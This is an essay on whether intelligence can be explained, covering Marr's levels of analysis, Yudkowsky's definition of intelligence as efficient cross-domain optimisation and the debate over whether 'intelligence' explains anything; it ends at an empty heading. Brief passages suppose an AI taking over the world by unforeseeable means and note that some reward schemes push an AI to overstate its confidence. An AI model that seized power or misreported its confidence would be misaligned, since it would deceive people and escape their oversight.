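# Do We Understand How Intelligence Works? Definitions, Ideal Theories and Mechanisms

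## Defining intelligence and explaining how it works

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to reach goals in many kinds of situations. Psychologists measure it in people, biologists compare it across species, and computer scientists have tried since the 1950s to build it into machines. They do not share a definition, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, catalogued 71 of them. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as black-box descriptions, which leave out how intelligence works internally.

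Agreeing on a definition would not settle whether anyone understands intelligence, because it is possible to say exactly what a system achieves without knowing how it achieves it. Most people don't know how their own abilities work. They can recognise a friend's face at once, for example, but cannot explain how they do it.

### One machine at three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT who studied vision, explained the difference using a supermarket cash register. He argued that a full understanding of the machine has three levels (Marr, 1982).

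The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, so given 478 and 256 it should return 734, whatever it is made of and however it represents numbers. It adds because addition, unlike multiplication, follows all the rules we expect of a shop's bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should stay the same if the goods reach the cashier in a different order, or if the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A customer who buys an item and returns it should end up owing nothing.

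The middle level consists of a way of writing numbers, which Marr called a representation, and an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure for working on them. Most registers use the procedure that children learn at school. The rightmost digits, 8 and 6, make 14, so the register writes 4 and carries 1. Next, 7, 5 and the carried 1 make 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, 4, 2 and the carried 1 make 7, giving 734.

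The bottom level is the hardware. In an old mechanical register, toothed wheels hold the digits, and a wheel that turns past nine moves the next wheel forward one place. Transistors do this work in an electronic register, and neurons do it in a child. Marr pointed out that the child and the register may well run the same algorithm. He also gave the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It played tic-tac-toe by the standard procedure that cannot lose.

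The top level gives a specification, which states what a system must achieve but not how. The two lower levels together describe a mechanism, which consists of the system's parts, their operations and their arrangement, and produces what the system does. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, note that rearranging the same parts produces something else, usually nothing of interest, and that the same arrangement can occur in very different materials. In their example from cell biology, two components that suppress each other can form a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and then stays on until the signal has fallen well below that strength. Biologists can work this out without knowing which molecules the components are.

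A second adding machine uses a long tape printed with the whole numbers in order, instead of columns and carrying. To add 256 to 478, it starts at 478 and advances the tape 256 places, so it also arrives at 734. The two machines would produce identical receipts and fit the same specification, but their internal workings have almost nothing in common. The column adder needs three steps for this sum, while the tape machine needs 256. With nine-digit numbers, the column adder needs nine steps and the tape machine may need hundreds of millions.

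Adders that work column by column can also differ in how they write numbers. Decimal, binary and Roman numerals can describe the same numbers, but they make different tasks easy. Marr observed that decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two. Binary notation does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

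Understanding a system requires a specification of what it computes as well as an account of its mechanism. Marr thought the specification was more important, and complained that AI researchers had for too long treated a working program as a theory of its task. He wrote that studying neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because the shape of a wing makes sense only in light of aerodynamics. Bechtel and Shagrir give an example from the brainstem, where a group of cells receives signals for how fast the eyes should move and sends out signals for where they should point. The cells integrate, or add up velocity over time, which is the right operation because a change in the eye's position is its velocity added up over time. Someone who knew every cell but not this fact would not know what the circuit was for, though the fact alone does not explain how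 the cells add anything up.

The number of levels is not fixed. Marr and Poggio used four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), and Poggio's *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) updated the scheme to reflect thirty years of change in computing and neuroscience. The psychologists Allen Newell and John Anderson both thought the middle level might need to be split into the algorithm and the mental architecture that runs it.

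*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) raises a harder problem. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths come from training. In such a network, the algorithm is hard to separate from the hardware, so an explanation may have to cover both. The top and middle levels have also become harder to separate, because some cognitive scientists now apply the idea of a best solution to the algorithm itself, asking which procedure an ideal reasoner with limited resources would use. Even if we knew which procedure was best, we would still need evidence from the brain to learn which one a particular brain runs.

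### Four questions that run together

People arguing about intelligence often mix up four questions: what counts as intelligent, what an ideal agent would do, how a given system does what it does, and how to build an intelligent system. An agent here is anything that chooses actions.

Defining an ability, working out its ideal form, explaining its mechanism and producing it are different tasks, as racehorses show. We can define a fast horse by its time on a stopwatch. A mathematician could calculate how an ideal runner with a fixed store of energy should spread its effort over a mile. A physiologist studies how a particular horse's heart, lungs, tendons and muscle fibres make it run. A breeder mates winners with winners, keeps the fastest foals and repeats. Breeders can produce fast horses without knowing any physiology, and did so for centuries before anyone knew what oxygen does in a muscle.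 A physiologist might still be bad at breeding, because knowing how a horse runs is different from knowing which horses to mate.

Intelligence has the same gaps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes intelligence as solving problems increasingly efficiently, with fewer resources and in less time. This answers the first question. One could use it to compare a child with a chess program without examining how either works.

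Bechtel and Shagrir contrast Marr with the Bayesians, who model thinking as the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence. Marr wanted to characterise the function that the brain actually computes, even if in idealised form, whereas the Bayesians characterise the function that it should compute and assume that the real brain comes close. That assumption may hold in a given case, but it is an additional claim. For example, if a shop assistant rounds every price to the nearest ten pence before adding, a theory of exact addition will predict the totals fairly well without describing how the assistant reaches them.

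Linguists had a version of this dispute. Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar specified how an English sentence divides into parts. Terry Winograd, who wrote early language-understanding programs, objected that nobody could make the theory run on a computer. Marr replied that formulating the theory and finding an algorithm for it were different jobs, and that both needed doing. This seems right, because the lack of an algorithm does not refute Chomsky's grammar, but we would still need more than the grammar to explain how anyone understands a sentence.

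The gap between building intelligence and explaining it is widest in modern AI. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a vast number of connection strengths until a network's outputs improve, but they don't write the rules by which the network turns inputs into outputs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) discusses an attempt by Hamrick and Mohamed to apply Marr's levels to the Deep Q-Network, a program that learns which actions earn reward. They put the task of earning the most reward at the top level, the learning algorithm in the middle, and choices such as the network's architecture at the bottom. This is a sound account of how to produce the network, but it doesn't explain how the trained network processes its inputs. Until someone interprets the trained network, applying Marr's levels to it yields only trivial answers: the representations are the lists of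 numbers inside it, and the algorithm is the entire calculation from input to output.

### Three tests of an explanation

A good explanation of a mechanism should enable someone to predict how the system will fail and what will happen if a part changes, and to rebuild the ability from the description. It is easy to redescribe a result and mistake that for an explanation.

Failures reveal more about how a machine works than successes do, because working machines with the same specification all give the same answers. Suppose the carrying lever snaps in the column adder. It now returns 624 for 478 + 256, but it still gets 412 + 356 right, since no column there reaches ten. The tape machine has no such lever. Its typical fault is to slip a notch, so its errors will be small, and more likely when the second number is larger. A binary column adder with a broken carry fails on a different set of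 sums from the decimal one, and returns 2 for 3 + 1.

The broken binary machine still obeys all four of the shop's rules. Buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the items nor how they are grouped into piles changes the total, and ringing up an item a second time cancels it, which serves as a refund. The four rules therefore don't quite define addition uniquely, although Marr wrote that they do. They need a further rule, such as that swapping an item for a more expensive one always raises the bill. Specifications can also be wrong or incomplete, even for something as simple as a till.

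Marr and Tomaso Poggio applied the test of failures to their own work. To judge depth, the brain has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. They published two algorithms for this, in 1976 and 1979, both for the same specification. Different algorithms fail in different ways when information is limited, and experiments on what people see gave evidence against the first algorithm and supported the second as roughly the one the brain uses.

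The housefly is a clearer example because its mechanism is simple. Werner Reichardt and Poggio found that a fly tracks a target using the target's direction and the speed at which that direction changes, with fixed settings that suit another fly a few inches away. Marr noted that a fly will therefore miss an elephant if it sets off after one a hundred yards away. We couldn't predict this just from knowing that flies are good at intercepting other flies.

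Predicting the effect of changing a part is a test of the same kind, except that the investigator chooses the disturbance. If we replace the ten-toothed wheel in the units column with one of twelve teeth, anyone who understands the column adder can predict that it will now add old British pence and shillings, so 7 pence and 8 pence will make 1 shilling and 3 pence. Someone who knows only that the machine adds has no basis for predicting this. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, XiXiDu (2012) likewise argued that the word "intelligence", offered as an explanation, has "no moving parts", so there is nothing in it to manipulate.

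The most demanding test of whether we understand something is whether we can rebuild it. Hillis and Silverman could build a tic-tac-toe player out of wooden rods because somebody had already worked out the whole procedure. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) applies this test to theories of the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. A correct and complete theory could be turned into a simulation that can see, speak and reason. Byrnes writes that dozens of theories exist, but that they contradict one another and that the simulations supporting some of them are toy models.

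The test requires rebuilding from the description, because copying does not show understanding. Anyone can duplicate the file that holds a trained network, and a breeder can produce new horses from old ones. Failure to rebuild is not always a sign of ignorance, since the builder may lack the materials. Astronomers understand the Sun rather well but cannot make one. A simulation that reproduced every part of a brain might pass the test even if its makers learned very little from it. Bechtel and Shagrir make a related point about mechanisms in general: without principles of arrangement that hold across many systems, a scientist could only simulate each system in full and appeal to the result. The scientist could change parts of such a simulation and watch what happened, but would have to run it again for each change.

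### The dispute since 2008

Much of the argument over whether anyone understands intelligence in this fuller sense took place on blogs and forums. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, started a good deal of it.

- October 2008: Yudkowsky, in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, defined intelligence as steering outcomes toward preferred ones, in many domains, for the resources spent.
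- March 2012: XiXiDu objected that people were using the word "intelligence" as an explanation when it explained nothing.
- November 2021: in a published conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked which successful predictions supported expected utility theory, which values an option by weighting the worth of each possible outcome by its probability.
- June 2025: Byrnes claimed that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which nobody has yet discovered.

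## Intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky developed his definition over several posts in September and October 2008. He began with optimisation, the steering of events toward preferred outcomes, and then added that it must work across many domains and use resources efficiently.

### Optimisation power

A Toyota Corolla contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of their possible arrangements is a car, and most of those that make a running car are worse than a Corolla. For example, shuffling the parts of the air conditioner nearly always leaves the car without working air conditioning. The designers therefore hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small that target was.

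He set out the calculation again six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, and a way of counting them. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, divides by the total, and turns the resulting fraction into bits by taking a logarithm:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

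A greenhouse with ten vents, each open or shut, has 1,024 possible settings. Suppose a controller ranks the settings by how well the tomatoes grow and arrives at the fourth best. Four of the 1,024 settings, or 1 in 256, are at least as good as that one, counting the setting itself. Since 256 is 2⁸, the controller has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. The best setting would have scored 10 bits, the 512th best 1 bit, and the worst 0, as each extra bit halves the number of settings at least as good as the one reached.

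Yudkowsky used logarithms because the fractions soon become unmanageable. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add up separate achievements. If the controller also picks the best of eight watering schedules, and watering and ventilation affect the crop independently, it scores another 3 bits, for a total of 11.

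The score measures how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were steering toward it. Chance alone would produce a 20-bit result about once in a million tries, so Yudkowsky took high scores as strong evidence that some optimiser is at work. A reader replied that the strength of this evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have done. If we know that any optimiser in the area would manage at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none is present, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

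The calculation also depends on the system's preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it has just exerted 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky ruled this out by asking whether the supposed preference shortens our description of events. Here it does not, because stating the preference takes as long as listing the 30 results.

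The economist Robin Hanson made the general point under *Optimization* that we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something unless we restrict which preferences are plausible. Yudkowsky answered that the preferences that are useful to attribute usually last longer than our observations of them. A chess program tries to win every game, so a short statement of its goal helps to predict thousands of results.

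### Many domains, few resources

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a great deal of optimisation power over chessboards and none over anything else. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can do the other's work. A human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky (2013) used this contrast in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to explain "cross-domain", where a domain is a class of problems such as chess or dam-building. Humans can work across domains because they can learn fields that are new to them, not because they are born with a longer list of skills that includes dams and hives.

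Narrow optimisers can be formidable within their domain. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a tiger will chase someone who runs and wait below someone who climbs a tree. But poisoned meat defeats it, because nothing in its evolution or experience prepared it for poison.

No system can do well in every domain. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern to exploit. "Cross-domain" must therefore mean many domains of a particular kind. Yudkowsky suggested that for humans these are fairly simple processes in an orderly universe, but he did not list the domains or say how to weigh one against another.

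The word "efficient" excludes brute force. As a commenter on *Optimization* noted, if trials used no time or resources, the best method would usually be to try everything. A greenhouse controller that tested all 1,024 settings, one per growing season, would find the best one and score the full 10 bits, but it would take more than a thousand years. A controller that found the fourth-best setting after 16 seasons would score only 8 bits, yet it seems much more intelligent. Guessing at random would take about 256 seasons, on average, to do as well.

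Natural selection was Yudkowsky's main example of an inefficient optimiser. It produced the bee, the beaver and the human brain, and it works across domains because it can exploit anything that affects reproduction. But it needed 3.85 billion years and, by the estimate in *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, the opportunity to run 10⁴⁴ experiments. Yudkowsky thought that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

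Some readers thought the score in bits already reflected the resources a system uses. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one argued that a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing and so scores zero. That is true if there is a deadline, but the exhaustive greenhouse controller has none, so its thousand years of trials do not lower its score.

### A definition without a mechanism

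In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky listed eight criteria for a good definition, the first being that it should separate form from function. He thought the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, does not meet this criterion. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane, because a designer needs an account of flight that doesn't depend on feathers.

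Two more of the criteria used analogies with flight. A definition should supply quantities, just as engineers calculate lift rather than only sorting things into those that fly and those that don't. It should also not be based on one species. Using IQ tests on machines would be like grading the Wright brothers' aircraft on a "Fly-Q" test designed for the average pigeon.

The definition should also let us compare systems with different goals. This rules out the average utility a system achieves as a measure, because utilities have no fixed scale. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences unchanged. An observer should be able to recognise intelligence from behaviour without knowing the system's goals in advance. Creative shortcuts should count, such as removing a chess opponent's queen from the board by hand. The score should be very high for something that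 could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, but not for something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted one.

Yudkowsky gave up the remaining criterion, that a practical test should measure intelligence. He wrote that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for a real-world problem, just as nobody can exactly maximise expected utility. He regarded both as ideals that practical methods approximate.

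Yudkowsky deliberately left mechanism out of the definition. The calculation uses only outcomes and resources, so two systems that reach the same outcomes with the same resources get the same score, however different they are inside. The definition is therefore a specification, like the rules of addition that both the column adder and the tape machine satisfy. Yudkowsky suggested that engineers are more efficient than evolution because they can "abstract over the search space", for instance by rejecting a whole class of designs without building each one. But he called this a hypothesis about human intelligence and kept it out of the definition. That was sensible, because disproving the hypothesis would teach us something about people without requiring a new definition of intelligence.

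He complained that psychologists' definitions were black boxes, but his own is one too. His full phrase was "mere black boxes containing human parts", by which he presumably meant that they rely on words such as "reason" or "understand", which are of little use to someone who doesn't already know what a mind does. His definition needs only a ranking, a count and a list of the resources used. This makes it a better specification, but it doesn't help explain how any mind works.

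### Toby's puzzle and the choice of what to count

The score depends heavily on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose the greenhouse also has ten switches, any of which would kill every plant if turned on. The controller leaves them all off. There are now 1,048,576 possible settings, and still only four are at least as good as the one it reached. Its score therefore rises from 8 bits to 18, even though it chose the same vents.

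The probability of each outcome also matters. If wind and rust would have left the vents in one of the four best settings half the time anyway, the controller's result counts as only 1 bit of optimisation.

A reader asked Yudkowsky how he would choose a measure over outcomes when real outcomes can't be counted as separate items. The partial answer in *Measuring Optimization Power* is that the measure should describe how probable the outcomes would be without any optimisation. This deals with the wind and the rust, but for a company or a government, one would have to work out what the world would be like without it, and well-informed people could disagree widely about that.

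The size of a target also doesn't measure how hard it is to find. Another reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a mountain range. Always walking uphill works on the hill, but in the range it can lead to a lower peak. If the hilltop and the highest peak are equally small targets in equally large areas, reaching either counts as the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure effort, which depends on who is searching. Two designs that an engineer sees as close together may be far apart for natural selection, which works through changes in DNA.

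A commenter called Toby illustrated the problem with two tasks that each require a string of ten million zeros and ones. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so a solution scores lower, even though composing a song takes more ability than writing the few lines of code needed to print ten million zeros.

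Yudkowsky answered that the repeated digit looks trivial only because our minds find the solution immediately, without noticeable effort. A searcher that could only try strings at random and learn whether each one passed would find a song far sooner than the repeated digit. He called the human sense of difficulty impressiveness, and thought it was a more complicated notion that one should build out of optimisation power. Impressiveness also depends on one's point of view. Deep Blue's programmers could regard the program as a single achievement, although the machine had to optimise afresh in every game.

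To bring difficulty back in, he proposed asking how hard it is to find a program that does the task. Short programs that print zeros are easy to find. This seems a reasonable reply, but it concedes that the number of bits does not measure difficulty. It also brings back the problem of choosing a measure, since someone must now decide how to count or weigh programs. (Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure settles a similar question by giving simpler environments more weight.)

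Accounting for efficiency makes the puzzle worse, because printing zeros uses almost no resources, and dividing 9,999,999 bits by such a small amount gives an enormous figure. The breadth requirement excludes the zero-printer, which can't do anything else. Yudkowsky hinted at this when he wrote that it is more natural to speak of optimisation across several problems. With only one problem, stating the goal may take as long as stating the output. His definition therefore depends heavily on breadth, the part he specified least. Toby then asked for one worked example of a score for intelligence, as opposed to optimisation power, and neither post under discussion contains one.

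### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Hanson said that this made little sense and proposed using a production function instead, a formula economists use to relate a system's output to its inputs. A bakery's production function, for example, shows how many more loaves an extra baker would add with a given number of ovens. Hanson wanted to describe a mind's performance on each task in the same way.

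*Economic Definition of Intelligence* uses an example to show the weakness of simply dividing bits of optimisation by computing operations. One mind achieves 40 bits using a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits using two trillion, so their ratios are equal. But the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller, so a random search would need about a trillion times as many attempts to hit it. Yudkowsky thought the mind that hit it was probably much better designed.

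He nevertheless doubted that a production function would do better. An economist still divides the extra bread by the extra labour to find what an extra baker contributes. Counting loaves works because one loaf is as good as another, but a second copy of a computer file adds almost nothing to the value of the first. Economists can use market prices to compare unlike goods, but traders need intelligence to set those prices. Prices also don't help measure how intelligent the whole economy is.

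An observer can't simply adopt the mind's own valuations either. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may really be that useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's criticism of the division. He admitted that it was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Under such an ordering, a greenhouse controller that reaches 8 bits in 16 seasons ranks above one that needs 200 seasons for the same result, but it can't be ranked against the exhaustive searcher, which reaches 10 bits in 1,024 seasons.

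Measuring bits per second would not solve this. One reader suggested it in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 discussion of the original post, and another objected that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

Hanson's proposed production function can show that one system does better on a small budget and another on a large one, an advantage Yudkowsky's reply did not address. As another commenter pointed out, we don't know what the 40-bit mind in the two-minds example would do with two trillion operations, and a single ratio hides this uncertainty. But a production function describes only inputs and outputs, so, like Yudkowsky's definition, it leaves out the mechanism.

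### Later versions

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted the definition for the institute in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He called it imprecise but useful, and compared it to the term "self-driving car". Engineers had made steady progress on such cars without agreeing whether a car guided by a buried cable would count as one. He liked that the definition concerns performance rather than inner workings, because performance determines whether an AI can replace human workers or improve itself.

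Muehlhauser used "optimization power" more loosely than Yudkowsky had, to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already used this sense, which comes from Legg and Hutter. In a footnote, Muehlhauser suggested making the definition more precise by choosing a standard set of preferences and environments, with a penalty for using resources. He would give more weight to science than to abstract art, and more to our solar system than to the inside of a black hole. This would produce a score, but someone with different priorities could choose different weights and get a different ranking.

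Yudkowsky himself was not very attached to the definition by then. In 2013 he acknowledged that the narrowness of a target corresponds poorly to most of what we can observe in history. He thought it might be better to discuss whether AI could rapidly improve itself in terms of the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", which plays chess, prices bonds and works out gravity from lights in the sky.

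He returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering toward a destination. They argue that predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose an AI gets a reward equal to the probability it gave to the correct answer, and one of two answers is correct 80% of the time. It will average 0.8 if it always claims to be certain of that answer, but only 0.68 if it honestly says 80%. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive to exaggerate. We can't score steering in this way until someone states the destination, because two equally skilled generals may be fighting for opposite sides.

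This version leaves out mechanism even more explicitly. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an engine is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion, and that a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside. For the same reason, they decline to define intelligence by a learning module or a deliberation module. Their examples include the stock market, which predicts share prices, and Stockfish, a program that steers chess games toward checkmate. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in *Reason*, noted that markets both predict and steer, and so meet the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they never required intelligence to belong to a single mind.

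They no longer sought a single number. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the same online material, answers "No". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argued more thoroughly for the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They too understand general intelligence as achieving many goals in many environments, but they see no principled way to weigh those goals and environments against each other. If one scoring model gives a system 3.56, an equally plausible model will give it a very different score. In 2008 Yudkowsky had worried about how to compare different amounts of resources, but the problem of weights would remain even if every system had the same resources.

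### What the definition lets one predict

Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that it will win much more easily than they can predict its moves. *Optimization* points out that this is unusual. To predict where billiard balls will stop after a shot, we normally have to work out every collision. With an optimiser, we can sometimes predict the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. If a friend is driving us to the airport through an unfamiliar city, we can't foresee each turn, but we can expect to reach the airport.

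*Measuring Optimization Power* makes clear that the concept of optimisation is most useful to people who don't know a system's mechanism or can't follow it in enough detail. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine might not need to think about the person's goals.

Its predictions are still testable. An observer can use part of the evidence to infer what a system prefers and how powerful it is, and then forecast what it will do in new cases. A program that has beaten every grandmaster so far will probably beat the next one. The forecasts may be too low if the system knows more than the observer. The observer can detect this when the system's plans keep turning out better than expected. The observer cannot make these forecasts when the preferences are circular. In evolution, for example, one version of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a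 third, which displaces the first, so there is no ranking from which to count the better outcomes.

The definition is much less help in predicting how a system will fail. In a post written after the 2025 book, the LessWrong writer Raemon restated the worrying kind of intelligence as *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*, which means trying again after failure, using resources in unusual ways and finding entirely new approaches. Raemon thought that the language models of the time had little of this and did difficult tasks mainly by knowing a great deal and matching patterns. Suppose two systems solve the same problems with the same resources, one by persistent experiment and the other by recalling similar cases. They get the same score under the definition, but the one that relies on recall is more likely to fail on a problem unlike any it has met.

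The same difficulty arises when part of the task changes. Yudkowsky observed that Deep Blue's programmers could predict from its code that it would win, even though they could not predict its moves. If the organisers of a match had switched to a nine-by-nine board, someone who had read the code could have said whether Deep Blue would still play well, or at all, but a spectator who knew only that it was very good at chess could not have.

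## Whether the word "intelligence" explains anything

Someone who knows only that Deep Blue is very good at chess can sensibly bet on it but cannot say how it wins. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, doubted that such a person has any explanation. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, he argued that "intelligence" explains a success no better than "magic" would.

### Kruel's argument

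Kruel assumed that an explanation must have parts we can change, and that each change should lead us to expect a different result. He accepted quicksort as an explanation of how a machine sorts lists because quicksort is a definite procedure. It picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same within each group. From this we can work out that a machine that always picks the first item will be slow on a list that is already in order.

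His next premise was that "intelligence" has no such parts. If we hear that a machine sorted a list by thinking, we learn nothing about which lists will take it longest. Kruel concluded that the word adds nothing and suggested two ways to check. One is to delete it, since an AI that uses its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology is just an AI that invents nanotechnology. The other is to replace it with "magic" and see whether we learn any less from the sentence.

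Kruel took the form of this argument, and much of its wording, from Yudkowsky's own *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), which complained that people called intelligence "emergent" as if that explained it. Emergent phenomena arise from the interaction of many simpler parts, which is true of everything larger than a quark. Yudkowsky accepted statements such as "chemistry arises from interactions between atoms" if a specific model of those interactions followed.

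When a reader offered superconductivity as a good example of emergence, Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity is emergent too. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later LessWrong post that quotes this exchange, argues that Yudkowsky attacks a weak version of the idea instead of the one its leading defenders hold. But his answer does show the problem with the word "emergence" on its own, which is that it applies equally well to a phenomenon and its absence.

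"Intelligent" is not empty in this way. People who disagree about the definition of intelligence still agree that a chess champion has more of it than a stone, which counts against Kruel's claim that the word has so many definitions that it could fit almost anything. One commenter pointed out that the nanotechnology sentence keeps its meaning without the word only because it already says what the AI will do. Suppose the sentence said that the AI will use its intelligence to take over the world in some way that nobody can foresee. Hardly any of the countless unforeseeable things an AI could do lead to taking over the world, so without the word "intelligence", the sentence would no longer give a reason to expect the AI to find one that does.

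### Comparing "intelligent" with "fast"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, commenting as Yvain, compared "intelligent" to "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start or a lack of effort by the other animals. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. A biologist could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles and metabolism, but the first explanation is still informative, just as a history of the First World War can be informative without describing the electrons in Gavrilo Princip's brain.

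Alexander thought an explanation becomes mysterious when it refers to something on the same level as the thing it explains. "Fast" explains why the cheetah won the race, but not why it runs so quickly. Likewise, "intelligent" can explain a victory, but not the ability that produced it. Kruel was therefore wrong that the word never explains anything, but right that it doesn't provide a mechanism.

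In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel said that readers had misunderstood the problem, which was that the concept of intelligence is too vague to use in estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage over people, or how large the advantage would be. He compared it to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. According to Ron Moore, who used to write for the series, the writers put in "tech" wherever the plot needed a solution and left consultants to fill in the details.

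This objection is harder to answer because intelligence, unlike speed, has no unit. If a cheetah runs at 100 kilometres an hour and a horse at 70, the cheetah will finish a 200-metre race about three seconds ahead, ignoring acceleration. Nobody can do a similar calculation for two minds. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, made much the same complaint and proposed reasoning instead from computational hardness, or how much computing a problem requires.

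Alexander answered that some gaps are so large that we don't need a unit to recognize them. A dog would make a terrible general even if we read it Clausewitz's *On War*, and it would also be terrible at chess, politics and cooking. Humans didn't evolve separate abilities for chess and submarine warfare, so Alexander attributed our advantage in both to a general ability. He saw no reason why more of this ability would stop being an advantage at the human level.

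Another commenter replied that this depends on the task. Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a person who could look up the right moves would draw against any superintelligence. The Tinkertoy machine could do the same at tic-tac-toe. If war or business had a best strategy that people could learn, extra intelligence would stop helping once they had learned it. Finding out whether such a strategy exists would require studying war and business rather than minds.

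The comparison with dogs also relies on one mind being ahead of the other at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, a combination they call "strange intelligence". If they are right, knowing that an AI is "more intelligent" may not even tell us who will win at a task nobody has tested it on.

### Naming something before anyone can explain it

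One commenter accepted that "intelligence" is not an explanation but did not think this was a fault. The word names a phenomenon that nobody can explain yet, as "iron ore" once did. Before modern chemistry, people could describe iron ore only as a rock with a certain appearance that yields iron after a certain process, and the name did not explain why it did.

The name was still useful, because people could use it to identify which rocks to put in the furnace. Chemists later found that the common ores are compounds of iron and oxygen, and that carbon in the furnace removes the oxygen. This explained why the process worked and why it failed on other reddish rocks. The commenter warned that "intelligence" might not turn out as well, since it may be that none of its current descriptions matches a real division in nature.

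Another commenter recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, compared intelligence to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as someone explores them. On this view, people call an ability intelligent only while they don't understand it. Iron ore, by contrast, was still iron ore after chemists explained it. Which comparison is better depends on whether the abilities we now call intelligent share a mechanism.

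### The general who won four battles

Alexander's example assumed that we can tell intelligence from luck. A commenter tested this with a general who wins four seemingly even battles in a row and declares himself a genius. A general with no special skill has an even chance of winning each battle, so about one in sixteen such generals would win all four.

Another reader answered that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, we should now be 93% confident that the general is skilled. That is about right if skilled generals always win. Of 100 generals, half of them skilled, all 50 skilled ones and about three of the others would win four times, so roughly 94% of the winners would be skilled.

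The answer is very different if skill is rare, with only one general in a hundred having it. Among 1,600 generals, 16 are skilled and win all four battles, but 99 of the other 1,584 also win all four by luck. Only 14% of the winners are then skilled. If skilled generals instead win 75% of evenly matched battles, which is more realistic, the figure falls to about 5%. A general would then need twelve straight wins before skill became the likelier explanation.

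People also tend to hear about generals because they won. The first commenter compared this to investment companies that start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the rest. Other evidence can help, such as whether rival generals admire the tactics, or whether accounts of the battles mention obvious luck. Predictions the general wrote down before each battle would be better evidence than explanations given afterwards, which are easy to invent.

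Even a long run of victories might show only that the general has a talent for tactics. To learn whether he is intelligent in a broader sense, we would have to watch him do something quite different. Evidence can therefore count against the claim that he won because he was intelligent, though Kruel did not grant this.

### Predicting a result without predicting the moves

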